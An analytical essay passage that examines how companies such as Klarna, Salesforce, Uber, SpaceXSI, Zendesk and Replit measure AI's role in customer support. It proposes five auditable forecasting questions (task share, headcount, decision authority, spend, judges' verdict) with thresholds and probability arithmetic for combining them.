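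In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company was recruiting people for support again. He said that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality" (The Star, *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people*, 2025). Ivanova (2025), in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, called this a reversal. Less than two weeks later Siemiatkowski clarified his remarks, and March (2025), in *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*, concluded that Klarna was keeping its AI. Siemiatkowski now promised customers that they would always be able to reach a person. Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support* reports that by early 2026 Klarna said its AI was doing the work of more than 850 full-time agents.

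Klarna's use of outsourced agents matters more for measurement than its change of course. At the time of the 2025 interview, Klarna was testing remote workers who log in when needed, and Siemiatkowski hoped they would replace "the few thousand human agents" it outsourced, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*. Klarna's own workforce fell from 3,800 to 2,000 by 2024 through "natural attrition", as Gizmodo quotes Siemiatkowski, but that fall can't show how many support jobs AI replaced because the outsourced agents were never on Klarna's payroll.

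Counting the outsourced agents also changes the task share. If 3,000 people still worked full time on support when AI did the work of 850, AI's share by staff time was 22%, far below two-thirds. "A few thousand" could also mean 2,000 or 4,000, which would make the share 30% or 18%. The figures are rough and come from different dates, and some of the agents may have worked part time. Still, we would expect a large gap between the two shares if AI takes the short chats and people take the phone calls and long disputes. That division of work would also help explain how AI could match the staff's satisfaction scores while the chief executive complained about quality, since customers with easy problems are easier to please.

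Klarna had reasons to publish each version. Fortune (2024) noted that Klarna was approaching profitability in 2024 after heavy losses and was reportedly considering a stock market listing, so a number that suggested lower costs was useful. OpenAI could use the same number to sell its models. Sacra reports that by the time Klarna was emphasising human agents, it was also making human support a premium "VIP treatment" for some customers.

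### Job cuts at Salesforce and Uber

Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, said in a 2025 podcast interview that the company had cut its support staff from about 9,000 people to 5,000 because AI agents were doing more of the work. Salesforce then explained that it had moved hundreds of employees to other departments and had stopped replacing support engineers who left. Support headcount fell by about 44%, but fewer people than that lost their jobs. Salesforce also sells AI support agents, so publicizing its staffing figures helps market its product.

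Uber cut 10% of the jobs in its customer service division on July 22, 2026. The Star's *Uber cuts 10% of customer service jobs to ‘embrace’ AI* (2026) reports that this was the first time Uber had tied layoffs to AI. But the division's head, Megha Yethadka, wrote in a memo to its staff that the team had "made some strides" with AI and needed "an effective organisation to layer AI on". By her account, Uber cut the jobs to prepare for AI, which is different from cutting them because AI already did the work.

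The Next Web's *Uber cuts 10% of customer-service jobs* (2026) points out that Uber doesn't publish the size of the division, so outsiders can't turn the 10% into a number of people. Uber also told the division's remote workers to move to an office, and some may leave as a result. In September it announced that it would cut 10% of its whole workforce, previously about 36,600 people. Axios' *Uber to cut 10% of workforce* (2026) reports that the company's memo gave layers of management as the reason and didn't cite AI. If a support division of 1,000 people lost 10% in each round, it would have 810 left. A headcount question covering the whole year would record a 19% fall, although Uber would have mentioned AI for only 100 of the 190 lost jobs.

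If Uber hoped that investors would reward it for mentioning AI, they didn't, since the share price barely moved in July.

### More tickets, no new hires

SpaceXSI, SpaceX's AI business, took over Cursor, a maker of coding software, in August 2026 and merged the two support teams. On September 22, SpaceXSI (2026) reported that support tickets had risen 175% and that it had hired nobody, which it credited to its own product, Grok Bot. It said that without the bot it "might have hired 200 additional people".

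A rise of 175% means 2.75 times as many tickets. If SpaceXSI would otherwise have hired in proportion, 200 new people would be 1.75 times the existing team, which would make that team about 114 people. Suppose they handle as many tickets as before. AI must then be handling the rest:

1.75 / 2.75 = 64% of all tickets.

But the same numbers are possible even if AI closes no tickets alone. SpaceXSI's sales page *AI-powered customer support* advertises "3x more tickets handled per agent". A team that works three times as fast can handle 2.75 times as many tickets with a person still answering every one. The claim about hiring is therefore consistent with a task share anywhere from zero to about two-thirds. The rise in tickets may also be partly temporary, because SpaceXSI was launching a product at the time. The 200 hires are the company's guess about hiring that didn't happen.

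SpaceXSI sells Grok Bot, so it has an interest in the number. It also says it has resolved tickets for as little as $0.20 to $0.30, compared with $1 to $4 for traditional AI support tools. That price may not last. *Grok Bot is growing fast* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, has called Grok Bot's costs "unsustainably high" compared with its revenue, though he was talking about the whole product and not about support.

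The figure for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, is bigger but harder to interpret. In August 2026 SpaceX's AI business announced that its voice system was resolving more than 15,000 Starlink customer support and sales calls a day. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok Voice is handling 15,000 Starlink calls a day at production scale* (2026) called this proof that the system can replace a human call centre. But 15,000 calls would be 75% of the total if Starlink gets 20,000 a day and 25% if it gets 60,000. The figure also includes sales calls, so it doesn't measure customer support alone.

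### Zendesk's "up to 90%"

The highest figure comes from Tom Eggemeier, chief executive of the support software company Zendesk, who told Fortune in November 2026 that AI agents resolved "between 80 and 90%" of customer support interactions and people handled the rest. Tutova makes clear in her article that he was describing Zendesk's most advanced customers. But the headline is that AI is "already doing up to 90% of its customer service", which readers could take to mean Zendesk's own support desk or all of its customers.

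Zendesk's 90% figure is for its most advanced customers, and Zendesk can decide which customers those are. A company whose customers mostly ask about delivery dates will reach 90% sooner than a bank will. The average across all Zendesk customers must be lower, and Intercom's average is 67%. Zendesk charges for resolutions, so a high figure attracts buyers and raises revenue. The headline reporting the figure also mentions a possible stock market listing.

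Eggemeier doesn't expect AI to eliminate customer support jobs. He thinks people will do a smaller share of the work because the total is growing so fast. He says he contacted companies' customer service about ten times in one week, more than in the previous year. If requests grow fivefold and AI resolves 80% of them, people still handle as many as before.

### The cases side by side

The table shows what the companies or their executives have published under each measure. An empty cell means no figure or description is available. The table includes Replit, which sells AI coding tools, because its chief executive, Amjad Masad, explained in October 2026 who makes the decisions on its support desk.

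| Case | Task share | Headcount | Decision authority | Spend without approval | Judges' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klarna, February 2024 | Two-thirds of chats, "work of 700 agents" | | Assistant manages refunds and returns, share unknown | | Customer ratings equal to the staff's |
| Klarna, 2025 to early 2026 | Work of more than 850 agents | A few thousand outsourced agents remained in 2025 | | | Chief executive reported "lower quality" |
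| Salesforce, 2025 | | About 9,000 to 5,000 | | | |
| Uber, July 2026 | | Down 10% from an unpublished total | | | |
| Starlink, August 2026 | 15,000 support and sales calls a day | | AI ships replacement hardware | | |
| SpaceXSI, September 2026 | | No new hires, with tickets up 175% | People approved every change at first | | |
| Replit, October 2026 | AI gathers the facts of each case | | Employees decide replies and fixes | | |
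| Zendesk's most advanced customers, November 2026 | 80% to 90% of interactions | | | | |

No company has published how much its AI gives out in refunds and credits, although its accountants could calculate this more easily than any other measure. The last column contains no independent assessments, only the satisfaction scores Klarna reported and its chief executive's later opinion.

No row has figures for both the share of work AI does and the change in support staff, so nobody can compare the two. Salesforce passes a headcount test that requires a 40% fall, but it would also need fewer staff if fewer customers asked for help, so Benioff's numbers don't show how much of the work AI does. Zendesk's best customers would pass an 80% task-share test but may employ as many support staff as before. At 10%, Uber would fail any demanding headcount test, and its memo suggests it would fail a task-share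 test too.

The gap between task share and authority is clearest at SpaceXSI. *Using Grok Bot to detect and respond to incidents* (Bowie and Hopkinson, 2026) describes how, in September, one of the company's bots cleared 204 tickets in about 10 minutes after an outage, and a support engineer reviewed and approved the batch. The AI closed all the tickets without having formal authority over any of them. If the review took the whole 10 minutes, the engineer spent about three seconds on each ticket. That may have been enough, since all the customers had the same problem and the team could previously have sent them a bulk reply, with less control over who received it.

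Masad calls Replit a "self-driving company", but EconoTimes' *Replit Describes AI-Assisted Triage for Customer Support Requests* (2026) explains that AI agents only collect the code and ticket details. Employees decide what to tell the customer and whether to change the software. AI therefore runs Replit's support if the measure is the company's own description, but not if it is decision authority.

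### Five questions for one support desk

A company's claim could be tested under all five measures if the company opened its records. The questions below use the same definitions. "Support" covers every customer request about an order, account or product, by phone, chat, email or app, in every country, whether employees or contractors handle it. Sales calls don't count. "AI" means software that uses a machine-learning model to write the reply or choose the action, which excludes fixed menus and simple rules. The test period is January to March 2028, and the baseline is the same months of 2027, so the company would have to start keeping records almost immediately.

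| Measure | Population | Threshold for "yes" | Quality condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task share | All support requests, weighted by the staff minutes each type took in the baseline | AI closes at least 80%, and no person reads or writes a message | At most 10% of customers return with the same problem within seven days |
| Headcount | Everyone doing support, in full-time equivalents | At least 50% below the baseline | At least 90% as many active customers as in the baseline |
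| Decision authority | Decisions on refunds, credits, replacements and account closures | At least 90% take effect before a person approves them | Blind reviewers would reverse at most 2% |
| Spend | Value of the refunds, credits and replacements that customers request | AI decides at least 50% without prior approval | Wrong decisions cost no larger share of the total than in the baseline |
| Judges' verdict | 400 requests drawn at random | Judges prefer the AI's reply to an experienced employee's at least 45% of the time | AI's serious mistakes cost no more per request than the staff's did |

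A question writer could defend other thresholds. The judges' threshold is 45% instead of 50% to allow for chance. The threshold is lower for value (half) than for decisions (90%) because a few large refunds can account for most of the money.

An independent audit firm that sells no AI would collect the evidence and publish a one-page result by June 30, 2028. Staff at a forecasting site could then settle four of the questions in minutes.

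| Measure | Source | Fallback | Resolver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task share | Audit of 2,000 requests from the ticket and phone logs | Company's service report, if it uses the same definition | Forecasting site's staff |
| Headcount | Payroll and contractors' invoices | Hours on staff schedules | Forecasting site's staff |
| Decision authority | Decision logs and software permissions | Audit of April to June 2028 | Forecasting site's staff |
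| Spend | Payment ledger matched to the decision logs | Audit of April to June 2028 | Forecasting site's staff |
| Judges' verdict | Judges' choices, which the auditor counts | Reserve judges named in advance | Nine judges, each pair of replies decided by majority |

If the fallback also fails by September 30, 2028, the question is void. With 2,000 requests, a result near 80% could be off by about two percentage points in either direction by chance, or somewhat more after weighting, so the rules should use the auditor's central estimate to decide the question.

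The most likely dispute about task share is whether a customer who stops replying has been helped. The criteria can require that the customer not contact the company on any channel for seven days before the case counts as resolved. They can also require the auditor to ask 200 of these customers whether their problem was solved. If 15% say no, the auditor removes 15% of the silent cases from the AI's total.

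People will argue about which workers to include in a support headcount, as the cases of Klarna and Salesforce suggest. Defining headcount by hours spent on support requests, regardless of employer or job title, prevents this. An employee who moves to the sales department then drops out of the count, but support work that moves to an outside call centre stays in it.

Companies and critics will probably disagree about batch approvals when they measure authority. The rule suggested earlier for refunds would settle this, because it counts an approval as a person's decision only if that person opened the case first. The 204 tickets would then count as the AI's decisions unless the engineer had opened each one before approving it.

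The spend question needs a rule for valuing replacement goods, because a company could otherwise record a $400 phone at the $150 it cost to make. The criteria should use the price the customer paid. They should also treat all payments to one customer within 30 days as one payment, as they do for suppliers.

If AI has taken over customer support by 2028, there may be no experienced employees left for the judges to compare it with. The auditor should therefore have a random group of staff with at least a year's experience answer a set of requests during the baseline quarter, and store their replies. In 2028, the AI would answer the same requests with the same product information and without access to the stored replies.

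Most companies will refuse to do any of this. Without their help, a question writer can still ask about what a company publishes: "By December 31, 2027, will Klarna state publicly that its AI assistant does the work of at least 1,000 full-time agents?" If Klarna says nothing, the answer is no. The question is easy to settle, and forecasters have two earlier figures to work from, 700 and 850. But it only covers what Klarna announces, and Klarna could reach 1,000 by changing how it converts chats to agents.

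### What it costs to require everything at once

Someone who says that AI "runs" a support desk usually means several of these things together, and a question writer may be tempted to require them all. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.7 to each of four conditions: the thresholds for task share, headcount, decision authority and the judges' verdict. If the four are independent, the chance that all are met is

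0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.24.

If the conditions always succeed or fail together, the chance that all of them are met is 70%. Two forecasters who agree on the probability of each condition could therefore publish 24% and 70%, and a reader would think they disagreed about AI.

The rule for combining the conditions matters just as much:

| Rule for "yes" | If independent | If they move together |
|---|---|---|
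| All four conditions | 24% | 70% |
| At least three | 65% | 70% |
| At least one | 99% | 70% |

Requiring a desk to meet three or more conditions makes the answer much less sensitive to how the conditions are related, at least between these two extremes. But it also lets a desk pass with one glaring failure, such as judges thinking the AI's replies are bad.

In customer support, the four conditions are probably partly correlated. Decision authority and spend should move closely together, because the same software permissions control both. Headcount depends heavily on how many requests come in, so it can stay flat while the other measures rise, as SpaceXSI and Zendesk both expect. If there is a 50% chance that all four conditions share one cause and a 50% chance that they are independent, the probability of meeting all four is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.47.

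It is better to forecast each measure separately and publish all the numbers. If the writer needs a single answer for a headline, they should state the combining rule before forecasting opens and show the separate probabilities beside the combined one.

Each of the five questions has the same problem, because each combines a threshold with a quality condition. If a forecaster gives an 80% chance that AI will close enough requests and an 80% chance that few enough customers will come back, the probability of both could be anywhere from 60% to 80%. The auditor should publish the two results separately even when the answer is "no", because an AI that closes 85% of requests while 12% of customers return is very different from one that closes 30%.
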